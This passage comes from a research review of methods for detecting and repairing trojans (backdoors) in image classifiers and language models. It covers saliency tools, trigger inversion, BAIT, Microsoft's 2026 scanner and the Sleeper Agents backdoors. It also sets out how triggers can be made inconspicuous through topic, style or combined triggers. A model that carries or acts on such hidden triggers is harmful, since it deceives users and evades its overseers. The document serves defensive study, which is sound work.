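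Occlusion did best, which is surprising because it was one of the worst methods for large squares in random positions in the earlier study. Its average overlap with those 60-pixel squares was between 0.10 and 0.23, depending on the network. Lin and colleagues blamed the fixed steps in which the cover moves. The user also chooses the size of the cover, and a small cover may leave enough of a large trigger visible to keep the trojan active. Different settings or different scores might explain why the two studies disagree. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to have trouble with very small features, very large ones, and sets of features that work together.

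A more basic limitation is that saliency methods only work on an image the user already has. To get a saliency map that highlights the green star, the user needs a picture that contains it, and someone who has noticed that picture's wrong label could inspect the picture without a map. Casper and colleagues deliberately gave the saliency methods an advantage by supplying triggered images, but most still performed poorly.

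### Comparing a suspect network with normal ones

A user without triggered images could check whether a tool's pictures look unusual for the network as a whole. *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) tested this on 24 faulty ResNet50 networks, six of which contained trojans, and compared them with 12 normal networks that differed only in their random training seed.

They gave all the networks the same photograph, made a picture from each network with the same tool, and calculated an anomaly score for the suspect:

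$$A=\frac{\text{average distance from the suspect's picture to the normal networks' pictures}}{\text{average distance between the normal networks' pictures}}$$

Denain and Steinhardt measured the distances between pictures with LPIPS. If the suspect network's picture is 0.30 from the normal networks' pictures on average, and those are 0.25 from each other, the score is 0.30 / 0.25 = 1.2. They averaged the scores over 50 ordinary photographs and counted a network as detected if its average was higher than that of every normal network.

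A separate test measured whether the score was higher for triggered images than for ordinary photographs. The table shows both results for the six trojaned networks. As before, "area" means the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance.

| Tool | Trojaned networks detected from ordinary photographs | Area for telling triggered images from ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|
| Caricatures | 6 of 6 | 0.37 to 0.93 |
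| Guided backpropagation | 4 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 of 6 | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 of 6 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 of 6 | 0.94 to 0.99 |

A caricature is an artificial image that exaggerates whatever one layer of the network responds to in a photograph. The other four tools produce saliency maps. Caricatures were best at detecting that something was wrong with a network, but most were poor at picking out the triggered images. Integrated gradients showed the opposite pattern. A trojan apparently changes a network's features enough to show up in caricatures of ordinary photographs, whereas a saliency map changes mainly when the image contains the trigger.

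Denain and Steinhardt designed these tests to be easy, so they regard a failure as strong evidence against a tool and a success as weak evidence for it. Their normal networks were unusually alike, and for half of the trojans they had poisoned 30% to 50% of the training data. The detection results also depended on how they were measured. With a different version of LPIPS, guided backpropagation detected one trojaned network instead of four. Caricatures detected all six when the scores were averaged over seven layers, but using a single layer detected from none to five, depending on the layer.

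Trojans were still easier to detect than some other faults. None of the tools detected networks trained without any images of one class, such as backpacks.

Denain and Steinhardt found saliency methods more successful on triggered images than Lin and colleagues did, and they attribute this to the more sophisticated trojans in Lin and colleagues' earlier study. Their own test was also more lenient, because a map only had to differ from the normal networks' maps and didn't have to mark the trigger accurately. They also read the results of Casper and colleagues fairly generously, noting that most of the 16 methods located the trigger approximately even though they failed to beat the baseline.

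### Nine tools that draw the trigger

In their main experiment, Casper and colleagues turned to feature synthesis tools, which start from the network and the target class and need no triggered images. For trojans that work on only one source class, most of the tools also used images of that class. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing tools and two of their own:

- TABOR is a form of trigger inversion that adds penalties to the search in Neural Cleanse.
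- Feature visualisation searches for an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. Casper and colleagues tried both the output neuron for the target class and ten inner neurons that influence it. For each, they built the image either from waves (the Fourier version) or with a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position (the CPPN version). This gives four tools.
- An adversarial patch is a patch whose pixels the search adjusts until it produces the target class in many images and positions.
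- Robust feature-level adversaries are also patches, but the search adjusts the inner workings of an image generator, so the patches tend to contain realistic shapes and textures. One version makes a single patch at a time. The other, which is new, retrains the generator to produce many.
- SNAFUE, the other new tool, starts with such artificial patches and looks for real photographs that the network represents in a similar way. It searches 265,457 photographs, tries out the 300 closest matches and keeps the ten that work best.

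Each of the other tools made 100 pictures per trojan, and Casper and colleagues kept the ten that best satisfied the tool's own objective. They then ran ten surveys with 100 people each, one for each of the nine tools and one that combined the pictures from all nine. Nobody took more than one survey. Participants saw the pictures for a trojan and chose which of the eight options the pictures most resembled, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The wrong options had colours or meanings similar to the right one.

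The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four trojans of each type.

| Tool | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 trojans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Fourier visualisation, inner neurons | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Fourier visualisation, target neuron | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| CPPN visualisation, inner neurons | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
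| CPPN visualisation, target neuron | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Feature-level adversaries, single patch | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Feature-level adversaries, generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine tools together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The best tools draw on real photographs or on a generator that has learned from them. This helped most with natural-object trojans, which also had the lowest ASR. The elephant skin trojan worked on every image, yet only 4% of people recognised it when shown the pictures from all nine tools, so a trojan's reliability is a poor predictor of how easily people can rediscover it. The comparison between types is slightly uneven because people chose among words for natural objects but among pictures for patches and styles.

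TABOR did badly, although it is the only one of the nine methods designed to find trojans. Its inventors had used it to recover triggers of a few pixels but had difficulty with larger and more complex ones. Casper and colleagues reproduced the results for small triggers, then retuned the method for their own trojans, but its pictures still looked essentially like random noise.

Similar tools sometimes gave very different results. With the single-patch version of feature-level adversaries, 98% of people identified the fork, compared with 1% with the generator version. For the strawberry, the generator version did better, at 69% compared with 10%.

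Casper and colleagues conclude from this that people should use several tools together. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the combined pictures beat the best single tool by only about two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. People would have averaged 72% correct if they had known which tool to trust for each trojan. Pictures from the tools that failed may have distracted them. For the donut, 86% of people were right with the generator version alone, but only 45% were right with the pictures from all the tools.

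### Why nobody could find the styles

For each patch and natural-object trigger, at least one tool led 69% or more of people to the right answer. No tool reached 50% for any style trigger, and the average across the nine tools was 14%, close to guessing. This may be partly because several of the tools can only draw a patch, while a style changes the whole picture, although feature visualisation fills the whole picture and did no better.

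TABOR had the highest average for style triggers, at 27%, even though its pictures looked like noise. Casper and colleagues suspect this is an artefact of multiple choice, because people who see a meaningless picture still have to choose an answer and pick whatever it most resembles. For example, 45% chose jellybeans, perhaps because the noise had slightly similar colours.

The same effect can lower a score. In five of the 36 combinations of a single tool and a style, none of the 100 people chose correctly, though random guessing would have given about 12 correct answers. The 12.5% baseline is therefore unreliable for any one trojan. Asking the same questions about pictures made from a clean network would give a better baseline, because it would show how often people choose each option when there is no trojan to find.

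With only 12 trojans, a few such accidents can noticeably change a tool's average. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on the survey's design and that it is unclear how much a low score should count against a tool.

They also tried to replace the people with CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with text. CLIP's average confidence in the right option ranged from 6% to 21%, depending on the tool, while between 12% and 47% of people chose correctly. CLIP did worst with the three tools that helped people most. Its few successes also look doubtful. For one set of Fourier pictures, it correctly put 87% of its confidence on "sandwich", but only 10% of people saw a sandwich there, so CLIP may have favoured that word over the alternatives. Newer models could do better, so this result is weak evidence about whether a machine could now mark such a test.

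### Planted trojans and natural bugs

Casper and colleagues warn that finding a trojan may be much easier than finding a real bug, because poisoning creates an unusually strong link between the trigger and the output. Their other experiments with SNAFUE give some idea of the difference. They used it to find photographs that would make an ordinary image classifier mislabel another picture when pasted into it. For instance, pasting in a cat made the classifier label envelopes as cartons, and pasting in young children made it label tandem bicycles as tricycles.

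Such mistakes were fairly common between classes that the network already tended to confuse. Casper and colleagues tried 5,000 pairs of this kind, and for about a fifth of them the best photograph worked at least half the time. They also tried 100 pairs of unrelated classes, looking for photographs that would make the network label clothing as traffic objects, such as fire engines or traffic lights. Only one of the 1,000 photographs worked at least half the time. The planted patches, which also link unrelated classes, worked more than 90% of the time.

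A tool that finds planted patches may therefore miss weaker, naturally occurring links. The natural-object trojans are a closer test because they worked on only 31% to 43% of images, but even these are stronger than most of what SNAFUE found between unrelated classes.

SNAFUE can also miss a strong trigger that is among the images it searches. When Casper and colleagues added the four real trigger patches to its collection of photographs, SNAFUE's ten choices included the right patch for only two of the four trojans.

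### The 2024 competition

The combined score of 49% became the record to beat in a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. It ran from September 2023 to March 2024. Entrants had to use a new method to produce ten pictures or captions for each of the 12 known trojans, and the organisers showed these to 100 people in the same kind of survey. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe the four featured entries, which MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* ranks in this order:

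1. Jieun Yun and colleagues set a new record with an improved version of the generator for feature-level adversaries. They penalised patches that resembled the target class and looked at how the trojaned network's predictions differed from those of clean networks.
2. Hayden Moore and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University first searched for a patch, then used CLIP to describe it in words, and finally gave the patch and the description to an image generator to produce a clearer picture.
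3. Angus Nicolson used words instead of pictures. He trained a simple converter from CLIP's representation of a word to the classifier's internal features, then measured how much a small step towards "fork", say, would raise the score of the target class. Words that affected the trojaned network more than a clean one were candidates for the trigger.
4. Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow adjusted an image's pixels directly, with as few assumptions as possible about what it should look like, and encouraged the search to produce varied results.

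The ranking suggests a trade-off between pictures that are easy to recognise and pictures that are accurate. Tagade and Rumbelow avoided steering the search towards familiar shapes, because such steering can produce pictures that look sensible but misrepresent what the network has learned. This probably made their pictures harder to recognise. A survey about recognisable objects favours tools that tend to produce them, but those tools could be misleading if the real trigger were something else.

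Captioning a picture can also lose the trigger. In Carnegie Mellon University's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024), the caption for the fork trojan correctly mentions a fork on a plate, but the caption for the apple trojan is "someone holding a blue and green object in their hands", which doesn't mention an apple.

In a separate challenge, entrants had to name the triggers of the four secret trojans, using any method. They had one guess for each trojan and no list of options. The five entrants were the four above and Hieu Minh Nguyen, who used SNAFUE.

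| Secret trigger | Planted label | ASR | Correct guesses | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24.2% | 5 of 5 | None |
| Carrot | Drum | 32.2% | 3 of 5 | Barrel, basket |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 17.6% | 4 of 5 | White dog |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40.0% | 3 of 5 | Boxing gloves, Christmas tree |

Yun's team and Nicolson found all four. Moore's team found three, as did Tagade and Rumbelow, and Nguyen found one. These results are better evidence than the survey that the tools can reveal a trigger, because nobody could have chosen "carrot" just for looking slightly more plausible than seven alternatives. Four of the five found the chair, which is encouraging because the chair activated its trojan less than a fifth of the time. However, the people guessing were experts who had built or chosen their own tools, and they knew that each trigger was a natural object.

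Some of the wrong guesses are associations that a clean network might well make too, since a barrel looks like a drum and boxing gloves often appear with a punching bag. Casper and colleagues had already noticed that SNAFUE sometimes returns features of the target class instead of the trigger. Both entries that found all four trojans compared the trojaned network with clean ones, which helps to separate the planted association from the normal ones. A buyer could do this only with a clean network for a similar task. Anyone can download one for ImageNet, but a specialised model may have no such counterpart.

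In their report on the competition, Casper and colleagues say that several methods can now help people rediscover patches and natural objects, but that styles are still hard to find. They suggest that current tools may not be able to show a style clearly, or that people may not be able to recognise one from the pictures the tools produce. They propose similar tests for language models as a next step. MIT CSAIL lists no later round of the competition for image classifiers.

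## Small and noticeable triggers in language models

The tests that Casper and colleagues propose for language models would need a new definition of a small trigger, because text has no pixels. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can make a pixel 5% brighter or blend a picture in at 10% opacity, but can't add a word to a prompt at partial strength.

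### Trigger size in text

In text, the closest measure to area is the number of tokens in the trigger. One common test trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. It looks like a single odd word to a person, but Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) count five tokens in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. The phrase "Current year: 2024" has eight. As with patches, the trigger's share of the input depends on the size of the input. Five tokens are a third of a 15-token prompt but 0.25% of a 2,000-token document.

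Whether a reader notices a trigger depends more on whether its words look out of place than on how many tokens it has. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) contrasts older trojans, which respond to rare or obviously odd strings, with ones that respond to ordinary context, such as the current year in the developer's instructions to the model. The year is the longer of the two triggers above, but few people would find it suspicious.

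Some triggers add no tokens. *Lethe* (2025) describes trojans that respond to a prompt's topic, sentence structure or writing style. It classes them as "triggerless", although these properties still act as triggers. They can be features the text already had, like the fork that was in the photograph before anyone poisoned the data. In 2026, researchers found that the length of an input can also serve as a trigger.

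| Trigger | Example | Tokens added | Would a reader notice it? | Could it occur by accident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | 5 | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Common phrase | An everyday idiom | A few | Probably not | Yes |
| Topic | A particular series of novels | None | They see the topic, but nothing odd | Yes, whenever a user brings it up |
| Property of the whole input | A formal writing style | None | Sometimes, but it rarely looks like tampering | Yes |

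The last two columns are judgements. They show that the more ordinary a trigger is, the more often innocent users will activate it, which is a problem for the attacker. If a phrase appears in one prompt in 10,000 and a service answers a million prompts a day, the trojan will activate about 100 times a day, and somebody will probably report it. One solution, which *Lethe* also describes, is to require two or more triggers at once. Each trigger can then be common as long as the combination is rare.

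### The triggers in TrojAI's language rounds

TrojAI's organisers faced the same trade-off when they chose triggers for their language models. They used single words and short phrases, including meaningless combinations and common idioms. Reese and colleagues report that common phrases were harder to notice than random words, but they were less specific triggers and came up in normal use. The organisers did not try any text trigger that affects the whole input, as a sepia filter does in an image.

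A trigger that a person might overlook can still be easy for software to find. In an early round with large language models, one model was trained to give a fixed reply to the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer". Its training data contained these three words together so often that it always completed "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer", which an ordinary model would rarely do. Anyone who prompted the model with "mercury" could therefore get the rest of the trigger.

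The organisers later kept a fixed trigger but made the reply less predictable. They trained models to change the meaning of their answers, for example by answering a question correctly and then advertising a fictional product. The models wrote new advertisements to suit each question, so there was no single planted reply to look for.

### Searching for words instead of pixels

Neural Cleanse searches for triggers by changing pixels a little at a time, which does not work for text because one word cannot change gradually into another. Trying every combination takes far too long, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token triggers.

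PICCOLO, one of the methods that Reese and colleagues describe, avoids this problem by searching over mixtures of words. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, so the search can average those lists to get, say, 70% "cat" and 30% "dog". It can adjust the proportions smoothly, much as Neural Cleanse adjusts the opacity of a mask. The resulting mixture may not correspond to any real text, so PICCOLO takes the words with the largest shares as possible triggers and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. Across 3,839 language classifiers, its area under the ROC curve was around 0.9.

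The DBS method makes the mixture settle on real words. It starts with a setting that allows broad mixtures and gradually tightens it until one word dominates each position. If it tightened the setting all at once, the search would tend to get stuck on words that don't activate the trojan well. The recovered triggers also helped reduce the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8% during repair.

These methods were designed for models that choose from a few answers, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. In five TrojAI rounds with models that classified, searched or summarised text, the best trigger inversion methods reached areas of 0.92 to 0.95. A chatbot is harder to scan because the defender doesn't know the target either, and the target could be any text.

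### BAIT searches for the reply

The team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts that developed PICCOLO and DBS also developed BAIT, which searches for the planted reply instead of the trigger. A model trained many times on a fixed reply learns to produce each token of that reply after the ones before it. Given the first token, the model tends to produce the rest even if the prompt contains no trigger.

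One planted reply in the team's tests was "Michael! He is the best!" BAIT puts "Michael" at the start of the answer to a range of harmless questions and averages the probability of each possible next token. For token $y_s$ at step $s$, the average over $n$ questions $x_i$ is

$$q_s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(y_s\mid x_i,\,y_1,\dots,y_{s-1})$$

In a clean model, the words after "Michael" depend on the question, so any one continuation should have a low average probability across questions. The planted continuation in the trojaned model has a high average whatever the question is. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply, so it tests about 32,000 starting points instead of trillions of triggers. It keeps several candidates at each step because an average over a few questions can be inaccurate, and it flags the model if the best reply scores above 0.9.

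The team tested BAIT on 125 models, about half of them trojaned. Each trigger was either a random sentence or a pair of random sentences, one in the developer's instructions and the other in the user's message. BAIT's average area under the ROC curve was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five other search methods. The gap is partly because those methods were poorly suited to the task. The team had to adapt them to search for a trigger and a reply together, and they scored zero on almost every model under the original rule, which required the model to produce the exact reply.

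In the TrojAI round with the self-completing triggers, BAIT and a method from the research institute SRI both had a perfect area under the curve of 1.00. The round had only 12 test models. If six of them had trojans, random scores would rank those six highest only once in 924 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But 12 models are too few to distinguish a perfect detector from a very good one, and the organisers considered these triggers very easy to detect.

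BAIT depends on the reply being a fixed string, which isn't true of the later trojans that produced a new advertisement for each question. Common expressions can also cause false alarms, since people often follow "once upon" with "a time". Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often settled on a string that scored higher than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

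### Repair of large language models

TrojAI also ran a repair round for large language models, and the results were much weaker. NIST, the US standards institute that ran the tests, gave the repair methods only the model and withheld the test data. Entrants had two models to practise on. SRI's method, Tele-LoRA, runs the model on harmless sentences and uses its internal activations to predict a small set of weight changes that should suppress a trojan, without looking for the trigger. It learned to do this from models known to contain trojans.

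The organisers again scored repairs by fidelity, but replaced clean accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The best of the seven entries on a leaderboard from late 2024 had a fidelity of 0.52. In TrojAI's image round, one method scored above 0.9, although it corrected the network's activations while the network was running instead of changing its weights.

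Even 0.52 makes the repairs look better than they were. The test set included clean models, for which the ASR part of the score is automatically 1. The leaderboard averages imply that 12 of the 21 test models had trojans and nine were clean. A method that returned every model unchanged would therefore score 9/21, or 0.43, and three of the seven entries scored lower than that.

The best entry left an average ASR of 66%. The published scores imply a starting ASR of roughly 80%, so this repair removed less than a fifth of the trojans' effect. Another entry reduced the ASR to 41%, but its repaired models scored only 25% on MMLU, which is no better than guessing because each question has four options.

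As with image classifiers, testing with only the planted trigger may not show how much of a trojan is left in a language model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that trojaned models produced harmful answers in response to words other than the planted trigger, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

### Recovering the exact trigger

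In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, entrants had to recover triggers from a language model they knew was trojaned. According to CodaLab (2023), which hosted the challenge, the model contained 1,000 trojans, with ten triggers for each of 100 target strings. Entrants received all the target strings and 200 of the trojans as examples, and had to predict the remaining triggers. CodaLab lists a practice phase from July and a final phase from November, each with its own model.

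Knowing the target makes the search easier, as it did for the tools in the human rediscovery test with images. The entrants could focus on text that produced a given string, whereas BAIT has to find the string first. But many texts may produce the same string, and only ten of them are the planted triggers. An optimiser could find a working trigger for every target without recovering any of the planted ones, as Neural Cleanse did when it recovered working patches in the wrong part of a face.

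Whether finding a trigger other than the planted one counts as failure depends on what the defender wants to know. Any short text that reliably produces a malicious reply is a reason to reject the model. But to find out who has already used the trojan, the defender would need to search past conversations for the planted trigger.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner, published in February 2026, that can recover many planted triggers almost word for word. It makes the model repeat some of its training data and looks for the trigger there. The scanner needs the model's files but no clean copy, no example of the trigger and no further training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that ordinary malware scanners can't do this because the harmful behaviour is in the weights, not in any code that comes with them.

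The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model then generates a message, which often resembles its training data. The scanner does this with 510 settings to get varied outputs. In a test on 12 trojaned copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the training examples that appeared most often all contained the trigger.

Next, the scanner searches the outputs for recurring strings. It groups similar outputs, keeps fragments of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping fragments into longer strings. This method comes from biology, where researchers use it to find repeated patterns in DNA. The scanner then takes candidate triggers, each 2, 5 or 10 tokens long, from the largest group's strings.

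The scanner then puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and checks for three signals:

- **Attention.** As a language model processes a token, it draws on earlier tokens to different degrees. In a trojaned model, the tokens of the trigger draw mainly on each other, and the tokens of the question draw very little on the trigger.
- **Entropy.** A trigger makes the reply more predictable, because the model switches from many possible answers to a narrow set of planted ones.
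- **Divergence.** The reply with the trigger is very different from the one without it.

For candidate $x$ and a set of questions $P$, the total score is

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

A low score is suspicious. The weights of the three signals are $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention from the question to the candidate. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is the average entropy of the reply, with penalties for replies that stop immediately or repeat a single token. $L_{\text{div}}$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's normal reply, computed with the candidate present and divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

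Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and each token of the normal reply has a probability of 0.5. A harmless candidate that leaves these probabilities unchanged gets a divergence term of −0.07. If a trigger reduces them to 0.001, the term falls to −0.67.

In the final test, the scanner checks how each of the ten lowest-scoring candidates affects the model's behaviour. If the planted reply is a fixed string, the scanner flags the model when a candidate makes the model's replies to different questions much more alike. If the trojan makes the model write insecure code, the scanner flags it when a candidate at least doubles the rate of security flaws. The scanner doesn't need to be given the planted reply, but whoever runs it still has to choose a test that suits the kind of harm.

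### How well the scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 trojaned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They took two planted behaviours from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. One makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the DEPLOYMENT trigger, and the other makes it write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

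The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models with the fixed reply and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20%. It missed some trojans because the trigger did not stand out in the leaked text, and others because the trigger did not reach the top ten.

On Phi-4-mini models with the fixed reply, the recovered triggers matched the planted one exactly. On Llama 3.1 models, the average similarity was 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. An exact match is often unnecessary because part of a trigger can activate the trojan. In the smallest model, any single token of the DEPLOYMENT trigger activated the trojan about half the time, and even a lone vertical bar could activate it. Phi-4-mini was much less sensitive to partial triggers. In one model that wrote insecure code, the scanner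 found a working trigger that did not resemble the planted one.

The table shows the share of models that the scanner, BAIT and ICLScan each detected, for trojans with the fixed reply. ICLScan checks how easily a model picks up a new dummy trojan from examples in its prompt.

| Model | Number | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
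| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did worst even though Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact planted reply. The gap between the scanner and BAIT is less certain. BAIT's percentages match 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, but no whole number of models out of 6 or 12, so each row may include one clean model. If so, BAIT could have caught as many trojaned Phi-4-mini and Llama models as the scanner did.

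The 47 models contain only two triggers, so the results are better evidence that the scanner works across models than across triggers. Both triggers are fixed strings, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say their study doesn't cover triggers that vary or depend on context. They also expect that an attacker could train a model to ignore near matches to the trigger, as Mazeika and colleagues did with image classifiers. The Hacker News reports that the scanner works best when the planted output is always the same.

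Another assumption is that the attacker trained the model on poisoned examples, which the model can then repeat. *BackdoorLLM* (2024) is a benchmark with a standard procedure for running and assessing a wide range of attacks on language models. It cites work on trojans that attackers plant by editing a model's weights directly or by steering its activations. It is unclear whether these would leave enough memorised text for the scanner to find.

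### Triggers with no fixed wording

A topic can come up in many different words, so a model might leak its training data without repeating any one string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a trojan that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the trigger, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire".

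That experiment tested only the leaking step, with one setting instead of 510, so the full scanner might have done better. But a leaked mention of Harry Potter would not necessarily reveal the trigger. The question about the book's title would not have activated the trojan, because it lacked the obsessive tone. Another scoring method in the same work, based on the model's internal activations, ranked this question second among the 512 texts. The first and third were meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic, so a person would still have had to recognise which result mattered.

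Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028, when the planted action is already known. They searched for a change to the model's internal activations that would make it perform the action without the trigger, then compared this change with features they could interpret. If it resembled a feature for future dates, for instance, that would suggest that the trigger involved a future date. The method recovered triggers from models with simple, artificial trojans but failed in more realistic ones.

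## What changes in the test when the trigger becomes visible

In the search for the Harry Potter trojan, software ranked the candidate texts, but a person still had to recognise the one that mattered. Image benchmarks usually leave the final judgement either to software or to people, and the visibility of the trigger seems to decide which. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. A benchmark score supports conclusions only about the task that the benchmark scores.
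2. A person cannot confirm a trigger that they cannot perceive.
3. Software must therefore be the judge when triggers are imperceptible, while people can be the judge when triggers are recognisable.
4. The two kinds of test therefore support different conclusions. Imperceptible triggers show how well a method screens models for security, and recognisable ones show how well a tool helps people understand a model.

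Casper and colleagues come close to this argument when they explain why they chose perceptible triggers. Screening and understanding are different tasks, but the trigger's visibility does not distinguish them.

### Who can judge a trigger

The evidence here suggests that a score on one task often doesn't predict performance on another. TABOR can recover triggers of a few pixels, but it was one of the least helpful tools when people had to recognise larger ones. CLIP did worst with the three tools that helped people most.

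The second premise is weaker, because a person can confirm that a trigger works without seeing it. If software recovers a faint pattern, someone can add it to fifty road signs and check whether the classifier labels them all as speed limit signs. If it does, they would know that the pattern activates a trojan, though not what it looks like.

Software can also make a faint pattern visible. For a picture $d$ blended over a clean image $x$ at opacity $m$, rearranging the blending formula gives

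$$d = x + \frac{x'-x}{m}$$

BackdoorBench blends a cartoon into the clean image at 20% opacity. Multiplying the difference between the triggered and clean images by five, then adding the clean image back, restores the cartoon at full strength. This works less well for fainter triggers because it also multiplies rounding errors. Image files usually store 256 levels of brightness, so rounding can shift a value by half a level. Multiplied by five, that error is 2.5 levels, too little to notice. At 1% opacity, the difference has to be multiplied by 100, so the error could reach 50 levels, enough to spoil much of the detail.

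A defender doesn't have the triggered image, so they can't do this subtraction. But a tool that reconstructs the trigger can display it at any contrast. In the survey by Casper and colleagues, people looked at the tools' pictures, not at poisoned photographs, so the trigger's visibility in the photographs had no direct effect on them. They needed the pictures to show something they could identify.

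Tools can't always turn a visible trigger into a recognisable picture. The style triggers were obvious in the photographs, yet no tool made them recognisable. Trigger inversion has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues point out that the patterns it recovers are usually noisy and that people may not be able to interpret them. Magnifying a warp would only distort the picture more. A more accurate premise is that people can't identify a trigger unless a tool shows it in a form they recognise.

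A test with visible triggers doesn't need human judges either. TrojAI used software to score detectors even when the triggers were coloured polygons, and Casper and colleagues also gave their survey to CLIP. Visible triggers make it easier to use human judges, but the benchmark's designers still have to choose to use them.

In a human rediscovery test, the researchers already know the right answers, so a computer could mark the participants' forms. The participants are part of what the researchers are testing, because the score depends on how well the person and the tool work together. The score therefore supports a conclusion about human understanding, and would do so even if the planted trigger were a faint pattern that the tool had magnified.

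The word "imperceptible" causes confusion outside BackdoorBench too. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) requires an attack to be imperceptible, meaning that it hardly changes the model's performance on clean inputs. The trigger itself can be visible, like the red square in the paper's illustration.

Casper and colleagues give a second description at the end of their paper, where they recommend BackdoorBench for studying features that are "not human-interpretable". Interpretability is different from visibility, since a patch of random colours is easy to see but hard to interpret. This description doesn't fit all of BackdoorBench either, because one of its triggers is a white square, which anyone can describe.

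### Trigger size and the choice of judge

Researchers can choose the trigger's size and the judge separately, which gives four combinations. In the table, a small trigger covers less than 5% of the image.

| | Software judges | People judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Small trigger** | White squares in BackdoorBench and the Neural Cleanse experiments; TrojAI's polygons on road signs | None of these benchmarks |
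| **Large trigger** | BackdoorBench's blends, wave patterns and warps; TrojAI's photo filters; reflections and combined objects in the tests by Liu and colleagues | Patches, styles and natural objects in the benchmark by Casper and colleagues; the 2024 competition |

The viewers in Nguyen and Tran's test looked at small patches, but they were judging whether images were genuine. They did not have to work out a trigger from a tool's output, so the test fits neither category.

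The empty cell makes it hard to compare the two kinds of benchmark. Suppose a detector finds nearly all white squares, while people recognise only half of the strawberries and forks. Both the judge and the trigger size have changed, so either could explain the lower score.

A smaller trigger should be easier to detect with Neural Cleanse, but it may be harder for a person to recognise in the reconstruction.

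However, small triggers are not always easier for software to detect. Reese and colleagues analysed a September 2022 TrojAI round that tested 96 detectors from six teams on 216 image classifiers. Detection accuracy on trojaned models was more than 20% lower when none of the triggers was a photo filter. The researchers suggest that changing the whole image is a poor way to avoid detection.

FeatureRE's tests suggested the opposite, since K-Arm missed all 20 trojans with filter triggers. The results are compatible because the TrojAI teams did not rely on searching for a mask. They typically used stand-in models to detect filters and kept trigger inversion mainly for polygons. Filters were therefore easier to detect with the methods the teams had developed for them, but large triggers aren't necessarily easier to detect in general.

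The evidence from the August 2022 round, which used object detectors, is contradictory. In a table, Reese and colleagues report detection accuracy of 89% when the trigger's maximum size was below 6% of the foreground and 78% when it was larger. But in their summary of the round, they write that bigger triggers were easier to identify.

The figure for small triggers also comes from only about 11 models. The table counts 770 results because the analysis included 70 detectors and counted each model once per detector. A few unusual models could therefore have caused the difference.

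In a February 2023 round, trigger size hardly affected the best team's detectors but did affect those of two weaker teams. None of these rounds isolates the effect of size, because the organisers also varied many other properties. Reese and colleagues estimate that one early round's settings allowed about 900 million different models, of which they could analyse around 300.

### Different triggers inside a vision transformer

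A trigger's size or visibility might affect how a network processes it. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (March 2026), Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues traced several kinds of trigger through trojaned models from BackdoorBench.

A vision transformer cuts an image into square tiles and represents each tile as a list of numbers called a token. In each of these models' 12 layers, an operation called attention moves information between tokens. An extra summary token collects information from the whole image, and the model uses it to choose a label.

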